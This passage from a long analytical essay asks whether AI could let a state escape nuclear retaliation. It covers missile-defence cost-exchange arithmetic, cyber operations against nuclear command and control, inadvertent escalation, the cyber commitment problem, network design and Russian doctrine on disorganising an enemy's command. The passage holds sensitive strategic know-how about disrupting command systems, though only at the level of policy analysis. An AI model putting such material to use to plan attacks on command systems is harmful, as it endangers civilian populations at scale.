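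The fifth requirement, missile defence, matters most because it has to make up for failures in the others. Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate of 600 Chinese warheads in 2025. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave 60 for retaliation. If missile defence then stopped nine out of ten of those, six would get through.

Pimpale argues that accurate missiles could meet the sixth requirement. If missiles land within metres of their targets, the attacker can use much smaller warheads that produce little or no fallout. He estimates that a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which is within the range of wars that states have been willing to start. The estimate excludes deaths from retaliation, so it assumes that the other five requirements have been met. The taboo also seems unlikely to depend only on the number of deaths. A leader might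 still hesitate to be the first to use a nuclear weapon since 1945, however small the warhead.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it, which strategists call the cost-exchange ratio. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender would lose an arms race on these terms, because it would have to spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spent on missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be reversed. The rival could build more missiles, but it would run out of money before the defender did.

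The example requires a bigger fall in costs than Pimpale predicts. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reducing it to $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

One interceptor per missile isn't enough either. Pimpale gives current US interceptors a 55 percent chance of hitting their target. If each shot is independent, a defender needs six interceptors for a 99 percent chance of stopping one missile.

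| Price of one interceptor | Price of six | Spending needed per $1 spent on missiles |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $60 |
| $1 million | $6 million | $6 |
| $100,000 | $600,000 | $0.60 |

On these figures, missile defence would still cost six times as much as the missiles it is meant to stop, even after a tenfold fall in its price. AI might also make interceptors more accurate, so that fewer were needed, but the rival can add cheap decoys. Even if the defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each missile, there would be a chance of more than one in five that at least one of 30 got through.

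Whether AI could cut costs this far depends on how the money is spent now. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to production, including technicians, materials and components. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

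Pimpale reasonably answers part of this objection by pointing out that the price of components also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also carry heavy paperwork and security costs that AI could reduce. But he concedes that mass production relies on know-how that people rarely write down, and he calls this the largest technical uncertainty in his case for missile defence. The uncertainty is serious because his scheme involves around 100,000 interceptors in space.

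Cyber operations don't have this problem, because software costs almost nothing to copy and most of the expense is skilled labour. If Sulmeyer is right about the shortage of experts, AI will probably make cyberattacks cheap long before it makes interceptors cheap. For years, then, an attacker might be able to delay a rival's response without being able to do anything decisive with the delay.

### A sudden lead

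The case that AI could stop a rival from retaliating is strongest if one state pulls ahead quickly. *Superintelligence vs the second strike* argues that technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, and that automated military research could put one state years or even centuries ahead before the others could respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) shows how slow the response can be. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry US nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. If a rival's AI found a weakness in the design, the United States might not be able to replace the submarines in time.

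Pimpale's own estimates suggest that such a window would last between zero and four years. He thinks a leading state could learn to locate submarines in two to four years and build effective missile defence in three to five. The attacker needs both, so it would be ready in three to five years. The window would close when the rival's new submarines arrived, and a new design would take five to seven years at best, even with very advanced AI.

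But the rival has quicker options than designing a submarine. The easiest version of Pimpale's strike comes without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. A government that became suspicious could send them out, and the attacker would have to find them again. So the attacker has to keep its preparations secret. The part it needs most is tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, which Pimpale admits are hard to disguise.

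In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay for the legal and security site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would break deterrence, and what would follow either way. If deterrence holds, the country that builds AGI first will not rule the world, although it might win proxy wars much more easily. If AGI does break deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins the race, because threatened states will take desperate measures to keep their deterrent. They are unsure which is more likely. An attacker cannot hack nuclear warheads directly, because they are simple devices and not networked, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be a weak point.

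Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to harden their arsenals and perhaps to spread launch authority among more people. A state might even build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. An attacker would then need to keep its victim's network running, because cutting the link would block the message and trigger a launch. An ordinary fault could also trigger one, and Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous. Still, a frightened government could probably set up a dead hand faster than it could build a submarine.

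In reply, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the speed of AI progress matters only relative to how quickly threatened states adapt. If a threatened state is slow, a dangerous window can open without a sudden leap in AI. Even a sudden leap may not open one, because the leading state's armed forces still have to test the technology, change their doctrine and rehearse a very complicated operation. Leaders may hesitate even longer. Winter-Levy argues that they have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like but only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean, so the risk of retaliation is likely to weigh more heavily.

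The United States shows some sign of this lag. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 has continued, which helps the defender. But an intelligence agency can start using a better hacking tool as soon as it has one, while a navy needs years to put new sensors in the sea. The argument from institutional lag is therefore weaker for cyber operations than for the rest of the campaign.

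### Two cities or twenty

Suppose the technology worked well but not perfectly. Whether a state would then dare to strike, or to threaten it, depends on how its leaders view the remaining damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to AGI, includes a simple model of a nuclear standoff that helps to show what the two sides of this dispute disagree about. An attacker breaks even when

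V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where V is the value of a successful first strike, π is the chance of success, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. The more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize has to be. The more likely the strike is to succeed, the smaller the prize can be.

This example measures gains and losses in cities and ignores the cost of attacking. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of success and 20 cities at risk would need a prize worth about 2.2 cities to justify the attack. Limiting the damage to two cities would lower that figure to about 0.22, as would keeping 20 cities at risk but raising the chance of success to about 99 percent. Damage limitation can therefore substitute for near-certainty of success, which is why it matters so much to the argument about AI.

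This arithmetic assumes that losing 20 cities is ten times as bad as losing two. Supporters of damage limitation think this is roughly true. Most academic specialists think D is enormous in both cases, and that a sane leader would act much the same in either. They also think it is dangerous to threaten a rival's retaliatory forces, because the rival will respond by building more.

Better AI can't resolve this. It might raise the chance of success and reduce the number of cities lost, but D in the equation stands for how much a government minds losing them. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and states already at war may be more willing to accept such losses. He might be right, but that is a political judgement, and improving sensors or interceptors wouldn't test it.

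The model also leaves out the risks of waiting. A leader who expected to lose two cities by waiting would break even on the 90 percent strike without any prize. The weaker side can also have reason to fear waiting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war if they feared a rival would use powerful AI to end their existence as independent states. A large AI lead could thus make the lagging state more willing to risk war, even though its forces were becoming less secure.

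Supporters of damage limitation argue that it can be useful without a nuclear war, because American threats to escalate become more credible if a rival believes the United States could limit its losses. Pimpale expects a state with this ability to have enormous leverage even if it never fires a weapon. Winter-Levy is more doubtful about coercion. Following the strategists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, he thinks crises between nuclear states depend more on resolve than on strength, and a government defending its own survival usually has plenty of resolve. He adds that attempts to coerce nuclear-armed states through sanctions, cyber operations and information operations have had very mixed results at best.

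### What would have to be true

Pimpale argues that to prevent retaliation, an attacker must delay or degrade launch on warning, neutralise most of the forces that would normally survive, and leave so few missiles that its defences can deal with them. Delaying launch on warning relies mostly on existing weapons, but finding the hidden forces and building the defences both require a large AI lead that lasts long enough to build the hardware. He puts the current US lead over China at about seven months and the time needed to break out at two to five years, so the lead would have to grow a good deal. He thinks it could, because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments may become much stricter about secrecy.

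Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. They argue that being one step in front may bring no decisive advantage. A state might need to be at level 30 on some scale of AI capability while its rivals were still at level 15. Rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing the leading models, training their own systems on the outputs, sabotaging the leader's research or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't believe that AI companies can currently keep out a determined state, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to watch American progress closely. If the leader can't keep its best systems to itself, the cost-exchange argument fails too, because the rival's missiles also get cheaper.

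Critics also deny that an attacker could coordinate everything. Pimpale nearly agrees, calling coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in defeating launch on warning, because the preparations would take months, involve several military services and have to stay secret. He hopes AI could help with the planning. The academic critics of damage limitation would reject the plan even if the coordination worked, because they don't accept that any remaining retaliation would be small enough to tolerate.

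Critics dispute the condition about NC3 least. Winter-Levy accepts that a cyberattack might delay a response, and Pimpale's scheme requires only a delay from it. They disagree about whether a leader would risk the country on that delay happening at the right moment when nobody has been able to test the attack beforehand.

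## The view that the main danger is unintended escalation

Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree about whether an attacker could escape retaliation. A third group of analysts thinks that disrupting command and control could lead to nuclear war even if no state can disarm another. A government might wrongly believe that its nuclear forces are under attack, or might not realise that its deterrent has stopped working. A rival's cyber operation could cause either mistake.

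Specialists call the first of these dangers inadvertent escalation: nuclear use that results from conventional or cyber operations nobody meant as a provocation. The idea predates cyber operations. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, about conventional war between nuclear states, among the most important works on the subject.

### Shared sensors in a conventional war

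*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) argues that a conventional war could damage NC3 even if both sides wanted the war to stay conventional. Entanglement means that a satellite or radar that warns of nuclear attack may also help to fight the conventional war, which gives the enemy an ordinary military reason to attack it.

Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. US early-warning satellites detect Russian missile launches, which gives local missile defences time to prepare. As Acton explained in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Russia might attack those satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles could get through. But the same satellites are used to detect a nuclear attack on the United States, and Russia would also blind them if it were about to launch one. US policy explicitly keeps open the option of a nuclear response to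 a non-nuclear attack on NC3. Even if Washington only threatened to use nuclear weapons or put them on alert, Moscow would see a nuclear response to what it considered a conventional operation, and might put its own forces on alert.

Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window". If the United States expected its NC3 to fail soon, it might worry that by the time a nuclear war began it would have lost the chance to limit the damage, and feel pressure to act while it still could.

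Acton added a preface to say that the United States couldn't disarm Russia or China, now or in the foreseeable future, because some readers had taken this second argument to mean that it could. He argues that Washington plans for damage limitation anyway, and that leaders might be reluctant to lose the option, partly because they may not understand how badly it would work. He can therefore agree with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that second-strike forces are secure and still expect attacks on NC3 to make nuclear war more likely.

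According to the Nautilus Institute's study of communication attacks, the military fully expects to attack enemy communications in a war, but its plans ignore the escalation that could follow.

### When spying looks like sabotage

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three further ways that cyber operations can lead their target to misread an opponent. The target might mistake espionage for an attack. Malware (hostile software) might spread from a conventional system into a nuclear one. Or a third party might break in, and the target might blame the state it is already confronting.

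Espionage is probably the hardest of these to prevent, because states can have a purely defensive reason for it. In a crisis, each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and an intruder inside a network can watch continuously, which low-orbit imaging satellites can't. But a defender who finds the intruder has to work out its purpose, and leaders may have to decide what to do before that analysis is finished. Even if the malware can only spy, the vulnerability it exploited might let in more harmful malware until engineers find and fix it.

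Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, consider the risk of unintended escalation in a crisis between the United States and China. Most cyberattacks require preparation inside the target's network, and the network's operator often can't distinguish that preparation from intelligence gathering. A state might strike first because it had correctly recognised an attack in preparation or had mistaken spies for attackers.

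False alarms about cyberattacks can also last longer than false alarms about missiles. If a radar wrongly reports incoming warheads, everyone learns the truth when no warheads arrive. A skilled cyberattack might leave no sign until the victim tries to launch, so a state that suspects one can't take much comfort from finding no evidence. Acton adds that a state in a crisis may blame a hacker for an ordinary breakdown, especially if the staff on duty would otherwise be held responsible.

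An invented example shows how reasonable this mistake can be. Suppose a command link has a 2 percent chance of failing on any day because of an ordinary fault, and a cyberattack would certainly make it fail. In peacetime, officers think the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand, so if the link fails, they should put the chance of an attack at about 5 percent. In a crisis, they think the chance of an attack that day is one in five, so the same failure should make them about 93 percent sure that they are under attack.

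Fear of cyberattack can do harm before any crisis begins. Acton worries that a state might remove the electronic locks from its weapons in case hackers used them to block a legitimate launch. If it also pre-delegated launch authority, it might choose officers who can order a launch without electronic communications. These tend to be junior officers, and there are many of them.

AI could affect Acton's argument simply by increasing the number of intrusions. If agents relieve the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, states can attempt more intrusions, and defenders will probably find more. Suppose a defender has a 5 percent chance of discovering any one intrusion during a crisis. The chance of discovering at least one is about 40 percent with ten intrusions and over 99 percent with a hundred. AI may also help intruders hide, but each intrusion would have to be about ten times harder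 to find to bring the figure for a hundred back to 40 percent.

An AI system that could quickly explain what a piece of malware does would help the defender by giving leaders better information before they had to decide. It wouldn't tell them what other malware might get in through the same vulnerability, so the defender would need to speed up repairs as well.

The effect on control is less clear. Military planners can often estimate the damage a bomb will do to nearby buildings, but predicting where malware will spread is much harder because they can't see all the connections between the target and other networks. An AI agent might detect that it had reached a nuclear system and stop, which a simpler program wouldn't do. But if it chose its own route, the government that sent it might not know which systems it had entered, and would struggle to reassure a rival that found it in one of them.

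### A weapon that has to stay secret

Acton worries mainly about intrusions that the target discovers or imagines, while Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about intrusions that stay hidden (*Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, 2016; published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2017).

Gartzke and Lindsay start from a difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. A state can show off its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, because a rival who knows about a missile still can't reliably stop it. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés. Such displays help both sides judge how destructive a war would be. But a cyber weapon often stops working once the target knows about it. Stuxnet, the virus that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iranian centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Gartzke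 and Lindsay say that engineers had patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

The ability to attack NC3 makes a poor threat. If the attacker describes it in enough detail to be believed, the target learns what to repair, and if the attacker stays vague, the target can't distinguish the threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

Proponents of this view cite a Cold War precedent, Canopy Wing, an alleged US programme for disrupting Soviet command and control. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, it included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. In *Digital Strangelove*, Lindsay (2020) says that the Soviets learned of the US electronic warfare programme through a spy in NATO and changed their communications procedures. The United States could not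 have used such a programme to deter Moscow, because revealing it would also have led the Soviets to change their procedures.

Secrecy also misleads the target about the balance of power. The attacker knows it has an advantage and sees no need to back down, while the target stands firm too because it thinks its deterrent still works.

### A bargain that fails

Many political scientists think of a crisis as a negotiation in which both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing to a deal. The deal may fail if they disagree too much about who would win. Gartzke and Lindsay don't put numbers on this, but a simple example shows how a hidden flaw could cause a deal to fail.

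Two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. The attacker has secretly broken into the target's NC3 and thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning. It expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75 by fighting, so it won't accept less than 75 in a settlement. The target doesn't know about the break-in and thinks each side has a 0.5 chance. It expects to keep 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 by fighting, so it won't concede more than 65. Because the attacker wants at least 75, no settlement is acceptable to both.

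| Situation | Attacker demands at least | Target concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw is secret | 75 | 65 | None |
| Flaw is revealed and repaired | 35 | 65 | Attacker gets 35 to 65 |
| Flaw is secret, but war costs each side 500 | Nothing | Everything | Any division |

If the attacker revealed the flaw and the target repaired it, both would put the attacker's chance of winning at 0.5 and could agree on any settlement that gave the attacker between 35 and 65. But the attacker has no reason to reveal the flaw, because it expects to get 75 from a war fought before the repair and could get at most 65 from a settlement after it.

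A suspicious target might avoid the war. If it thought there was a one in four chance that the attacker had a hidden advantage of this size, it would put the attacker's chance of winning at 0.6 and concede up to 75. Gartzke and Lindsay expect nuclear states to realise gradually that rivals may have compromised their systems, but they think states whose systems have been compromised will usually underestimate the problem. Suspicion also makes bluffing possible, because a state that had found no flaw could make the same demand.

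Hidden attacks can also make a target too cautious. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models an attack, inspired by Stuxnet, that leaves a state less certain whether its own programme will succeed. The attacker wants the state to abandon the programme. The effect of secrecy on the risk of war therefore depends partly on whether it leaves the target overconfident or doubtful.

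The model's weakest assumption is the cost of war. A cost of 15 is far too low for a full nuclear exchange over a prize worth 100. If war cost each side 500, the attacker would rather get nothing than fight, and the target would rather give up everything. Both would then prefer any division of the prize to war, however much they disagreed about who would win. Disagreement rules out a deal only if the gap between their estimates of the attacker's chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, is greater than the combined cost of war. That gap can't be larger than 1, so a deal always exists once the combined cost passes 100.

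This is a serious objection, but it doesn't cover every crisis. Leaders usually have to decide whether to stand firm and accept some risk of nuclear war, and seldom face a choice between a settlement and certain war. A 3 percent risk of a war with a loss of 500 has an expected loss of 15, the figure in the example. A government that expects defeat to mean its own destruction may also value the prize at far more than 100.

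The hidden flaw may itself reduce the attacker's expected costs. Suppose the attacker thinks most of the retaliation will never arrive and expects to lose only 15, while the target assumes that a war would cost each side 500. The target would rather give up the whole prize than fight, so in principle there is a deal both sides would prefer to war. But the target won't offer one, because it thinks the attacker has as much to lose and must be bluffing. This is probably the most realistic version of the argument. It requires the attacker to be very confident in an operation it has never tested, but that confidence doesn't have to be justified. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes war games which suggest that such overconfidence is a real danger.

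### Discovered, undiscovered and imaginary intrusions

Gartzke and Lindsay describe what might happen in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether the attacker has compromised the target's NC3 and what the target notices.

| What the target detects | NC3 is intact | NC3 is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence | War |
| A compromise it can't repair | Bluff, or pressure to use weapons before losing them | Coercion, or pressure to use weapons before losing them |
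| A compromise it repairs | Spiral of mistrust | Spiral of mistrust |

"War" is in the top row because a target that notices nothing doesn't know it should compromise. If it finds a flaw it can't repair in time, it may give in because it now knows it is weaker than it thought, or it may panic and fire. If it finds the flaw and repairs it, the balance of power returns to normal, but the target has learned something alarming about its rival's intentions.

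Acton's scenarios mostly belong in the lower two rows, so the two arguments have opposite implications for stealth. If AI makes intrusions harder to detect, fewer of them will look like the start of an attack, but more targets will overestimate their own strength. Intrusions that are easier to detect have the reverse effect. A government could avoid both dangers by staying out of its rival's NC3, but not by hacking more carefully.

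Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest where a strong cyber power faces a weak one with few nuclear weapons, as with the United States and North Korea. The strong side is likely to succeed in attacking the other's command and control and has a good chance of limiting the damage if war comes, while the weak side may go to the brink of war because it doesn't know which capabilities it has lost. They consider the United States and Russia a more stable pair, because both have large, varied arsenals and defend their networks well. A large lead in AI could make other rivalries more like the one between the United States and North Korea.

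AI might also ease the commitment problem. A state with only one way into a network has to keep it secret, but a state whose AI had found twenty could reveal one as proof and still use the rest. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that the problem is less severe for an attacker with several routes. But a target that had just seen one real flaw would have good reason to fear others, and might feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost control of them.

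In his survey of cyber operations and nuclear weapons, Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation. He considers the commitment problem the most dangerous because it can lead even clear-thinking leaders to war. Most of the others require error or confusion, and he thinks leaders who calmly weighed the consequences would usually find reasons to back down. He also stresses that all 21 are very unlikely but matter because nuclear war would be so destructive.

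### How the shape of a network matters

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks both sides of this debate have paid too little attention to how nuclear networks are built. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), she describes three routes to nuclear use:

- Deliberate escalation, when a state uses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy, for example because it thinks a cyberattack has given it a chance to win by striking first.
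- Inadvertent escalation, when a conventional war threatens a state's nuclear forces, or appears to, and the state responds with nuclear weapons.
- Accidental use, when nobody has chosen to use nuclear weapons but a safety mechanism fails or someone misunderstands an order.

Schneider argues that the structure of the network affects which of these is most likely. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. If everything passes through a few large hubs, the network is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker can disable much of it by hitting one hub. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them can keep working after losing many nodes, but it is more expensive and harder to control. She combines this distinction with entanglement to get four cases.

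| | A few large hubs, limited paths | Many small nodes, multiple paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Separate networks with a few hubs encourage deliberate escalation because the attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage it will do. If the hubs are entangled, they are also attractive targets in a conventional war, and the victim may mistake an attack on them for a nuclear one. Spreading the system across many entangled nodes makes each node a less valuable target. But it also makes the system so complicated that its operators may not understand its weaknesses, and an unexpected fault could cause an accident.

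The table complicates the common advice to separate nuclear and conventional systems. Separation reduces the risk that Acton describes, but if the nuclear network still depends on a few hubs, it also lets an attacker identify exactly which hubs to target. According to Schneider, a state also has to pay for additional nodes and paths.

Real nuclear forces don't fit neatly into a single category. Schneider considers sensors, weapons and command links separately. Missile warning once depended on a few satellites that were rarely used for conventional missions. Modern states have many more sensors, so disabling one matters less, but the data flow into a few processing centres that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Cutting a centre's power might disable it only briefly, because it should have backup generators. Such a brief outage would mainly help a state that was about to strike.

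The trend in weapons has been towards fewer, more expensive aircraft and submarines, often with both nuclear and conventional roles. Shared parts such as computer chips, or a shared navigation system, could give many weapons the same flaw. Schneider thinks an attacker with lasting access to such a flaw might be tempted to strike first, but getting that access through the supply chain would take years. She is more worried about a crew on high alert who see unexplained faults in their aircraft and have to decide whether an attack has begun.

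Losing the few command posts would do the most harm, but they are the hardest targets to reach. The most secure links between them are domestic land cables, because an attacker needs physical access to them. Undersea cables are much easier to get at. Satellite ground stations often stay in one place, which makes their signals easier to intercept or jam than those of a moving aircraft.

Schneider concludes that the most dangerous attacks are those that undermine trust in data, and she thinks they are becoming easier. An attacker doesn't need to destroy a processing centre if a few false readings can make its staff doubt everything on their screens. A state may already have put its forces on alert or pre-delegated authority because it fears cyberattack, and in those conditions even a small error could lead to nuclear use.

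Schneider calls these attacks the most dangerous by combining likelihood with harm. A successful attack on a command post would be worse, but it is much less likely. She gives no probabilities, so the ranking is a judgement. She also classes the result of corrupted data as accidental use, but a crew that fires because it believes false data has chosen to fire. In Acton's terms, that would be inadvertent escalation.

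AI is already part of the systems Schneider describes. Software that combines data from many sensors can discard false readings and keep a warning system working after some sensors fail. An attacker would have to corrupt many sensors to change the overall picture, or get into the processing centre. But operators who don't understand how an algorithm reached its answer have trouble telling whether someone has tampered with the algorithm. They may trust a false warning, or learn of one small manipulation and stop trusting true warnings. AI could therefore make the data more reliable most of the time but leave people less able to judge them in a crisis.

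Schneider recommends extra processing and command centres where states can afford them, and better protection for the existing ones where they can't. She also wants states to keep manual procedures that would still work if operators lost confidence in their computers.

### Why cyber operations seldom escalate

Other researchers doubt that cyber operations are as provocative as this suggests. Schneider summarises their evidence, which includes databases of cyber incidents, studies of conventional wars, war games and surveys. It gives little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent, and they sometimes seem to calm them.

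These researchers give several reasons. Cyberattacks usually do limited and temporary physical damage, so governments have less reason to retaliate. People also seem to react less emotionally to them than to bombs. Attackers often find it hard to build and maintain access to a network, which makes cyber operations poorly suited to escalation. States may also hold back because civilian and military systems depend on one another.

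Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* adds that secrecy can reduce tensions. If an attack is deniable, the victim can decline to respond without looking weak, and leaders have time to cool down. Governments may also avoid destructive operations to preserve a valuable source of intelligence.

AI would weaken some of these reasons more than others. If agents can build and maintain access easily, cyber operations become less clumsy, and a government with many ways into a network can sacrifice one. Faster operations might leave leaders less time to cool down. But AI doesn't obviously make people angrier about a cyberattack that kills nobody. It also doesn't make civilian and military systems less dependent on one another, and a state with less control over the effects of its operations might have more reason to hold back.

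The Cato Institute argues that cyber operations have not caused escalation so far because states have used them mostly for spying and political pressure. It warned that the first Trump administration's policy of pre-emptive cyber operations could lead to inadvertent escalation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations may ease tensions in some political conditions and start a conflict in others. The lack of escalation in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis on the edge of war.

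Not everyone finds even the peacetime record reassuring. *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (Buchanan, 2017) disputes Joshua Rovner's conclusion that states can use cyber capabilities openly with little blowback.

The two schools are closer on nuclear systems than they first appear. Gartzke and Lindsay are themselves sceptical of most warnings about cyberwar and treat NC3 as a rare exception. Lonergan finds that cyber operations generally don't escalate, but makes much the same exception for threats to NC3. The public record doesn't show how large that exception is, because it contains few, if any, cases of a nuclear state discovering a rival inside its NC3 during a crisis.

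## Russian and Chinese views of stability in the information sphere

Acton, Gartzke and Lindsay worry about what cyber operations could do to nuclear forces. Many Russian and Chinese officials and scholars take a broader view, arguing that strategic stability no longer depends on nuclear arsenals alone and that its definition should account for information weapons. They often use that term for propaganda as well as malicious software.

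### From 1990 to the 2016 statement

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed a joint statement on strengthening global strategic stability in Beijing on 25 June 2016. The two governments then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter, 8 July 2016, from China and the Russian Federation*, 2016). Karasev reads the phrase "global strategic stability" as a departure from the US-Soviet definition of 1990. In his reading, stability now covers the whole of international security and is no longer a military category that depends on the state of nuclear weapons.

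SHINE's *China, Russia agree strategic stability vow* reports a complaint by the two countries' presidents that some states and alliances were seeking a decisive advantage in military and related technology. The complaint isn't limited to nuclear technology, so it would easily apply to the kind of AI lead that Pimpale describes.

Xi and Putin also issued a separate statement on the information space that month. The text, published in China Daily as *Joint statement between the presidents of China and Russia* (2016), supports each state's right to protect its security there under "its own laws and state system". This is largely about how governments may run the internet at home, which has little bearing on whether nuclear forces can receive their orders. The two countries issued further joint statements on strategic stability in 2019 and May 2025. Interfax (2025) reported that the 2025 text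 mentions a need for more cooperation on military uses of AI.

Natalia Romashkina, who heads information security research at IMEMO, a Moscow institute for international relations, tried in 2019 to work out what a wider definition of strategic stability should contain. She wants to keep the core of the Cold War idea and add other conditions. In her version, the international system is strategically stable if it avoids a large-scale war for a given period despite continuous disturbances. She also wants the major powers to agree on measures of stability, preferably numerical ones. US and Russian officials stopped discussing such measures in the 1990s, and nobody has yet supplied them.

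Romashkina lists eleven disturbances, including the spread of nuclear weapons, low-yield warheads and US missile defence, and claims that information technology is responsible for all of them. This goes too far, because her list includes the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a political decision that had little to do with computer networks. She later argued, more plausibly, that hostile uses of information technology make the other problems worse.

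### Disorganising an opponent's command

Russian officers have a more practical interest in the subject. In their professional writing, "disorganisation" of command and control means disrupting an opponent's command system until its troops can no longer carry out their tasks effectively. *Russian Military Thought* (Thomas, 2019), a study for the US research organisation MITRE, traces the idea through articles in the Russian journal *Military Thought*. Thomas says Western analysts have seldom discussed it, most likely because it stayed in the background.

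The planner first models how the enemy commands its forces, including who decides, what information they need, and how their orders travel. The planner then looks for the fewest points to attack and chooses the means, which include shells and missiles, electronic warfare (jamming and other interference with signals), malicious software and disinformation. Cyber operations are therefore one tool among several. A planner might combine tools, for example by using false reports to confuse a headquarters while jammers cut it off from its units.

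One of the articles grades the results on a scale of effectiveness.

| Effectiveness | Result | State of the enemy's command |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Collapse | Loses control of its troops |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Disruption | Loses control from time to time |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Impediment | Exchanges less information but keeps control |
| Below 0.2 | None | Still stable |

Another article estimates that blocking 40 to 60 percent of an advancing enemy's information channels could halve its advantage, for instance from 6:1 to 3:1. Such figures make sense for a land battle, where every delay in the enemy's messages helps, but they are a poor guide to whether an attacker could escape nuclear retaliation, because a badly disrupted command system might still get one order to one submarine.

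The doctrine is more worrying as a source of unintended escalation. *Military Thought* authors call killing the opposing commander and staff the surest way to cause disorganisation. In a conventional war, Washington could mistake an attack on a command post that also serves US nuclear forces for the start of a decapitation strike, the kind of misreading Acton describes.

Chatham House, the London institute, described in 2021 how Russian strategists expect AI to help. An electronic warfare system called Bylina is supposed to identify radios, radars and satellites, decide how to jam them, and send orders to the jamming stations automatically. Russian experts predicted that it would make electronic warfare 40 to 50 percent more efficient. AI could also produce false information in bulk, which would support what Russian theorists call reflexive control: manipulating opponents' thinking so that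 they make the decision you want.

Chatham House also reported that some experts did not expect AI to suddenly improve Russian electronic warfare. Russia had a small private AI sector and relied on imported semiconductor equipment. Between 2010 and 2018, American researchers published 58 times as many machine learning papers as Russian researchers did.

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a study of Russian and Chinese military writing between 2014 and 2024, found that Russian authors often treat AI as an asymmetric technology, a fairly cheap way to offset a richer opponent's strengths. Some think it could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. But Russian authors also fear that AI could enable disarming or decapitating strikes and so undermine nuclear deterrence. The study concludes that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than as an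 opportunity, while Chinese scholars tend to see it as an opportunity.

### Karasev's "cognitive attack weapons"

Karasev divides the effect of information technology on strategic stability into three "facets". The first is its direct effect on whether nuclear forces can survive and whether anyone gains by striking first. The second covers attacks on digital systems and AI, as well as accidental faults. The third is the nature of the networks, which let attackers operate across borders, hide their identity and buy many of the parts of a cyber weapon.

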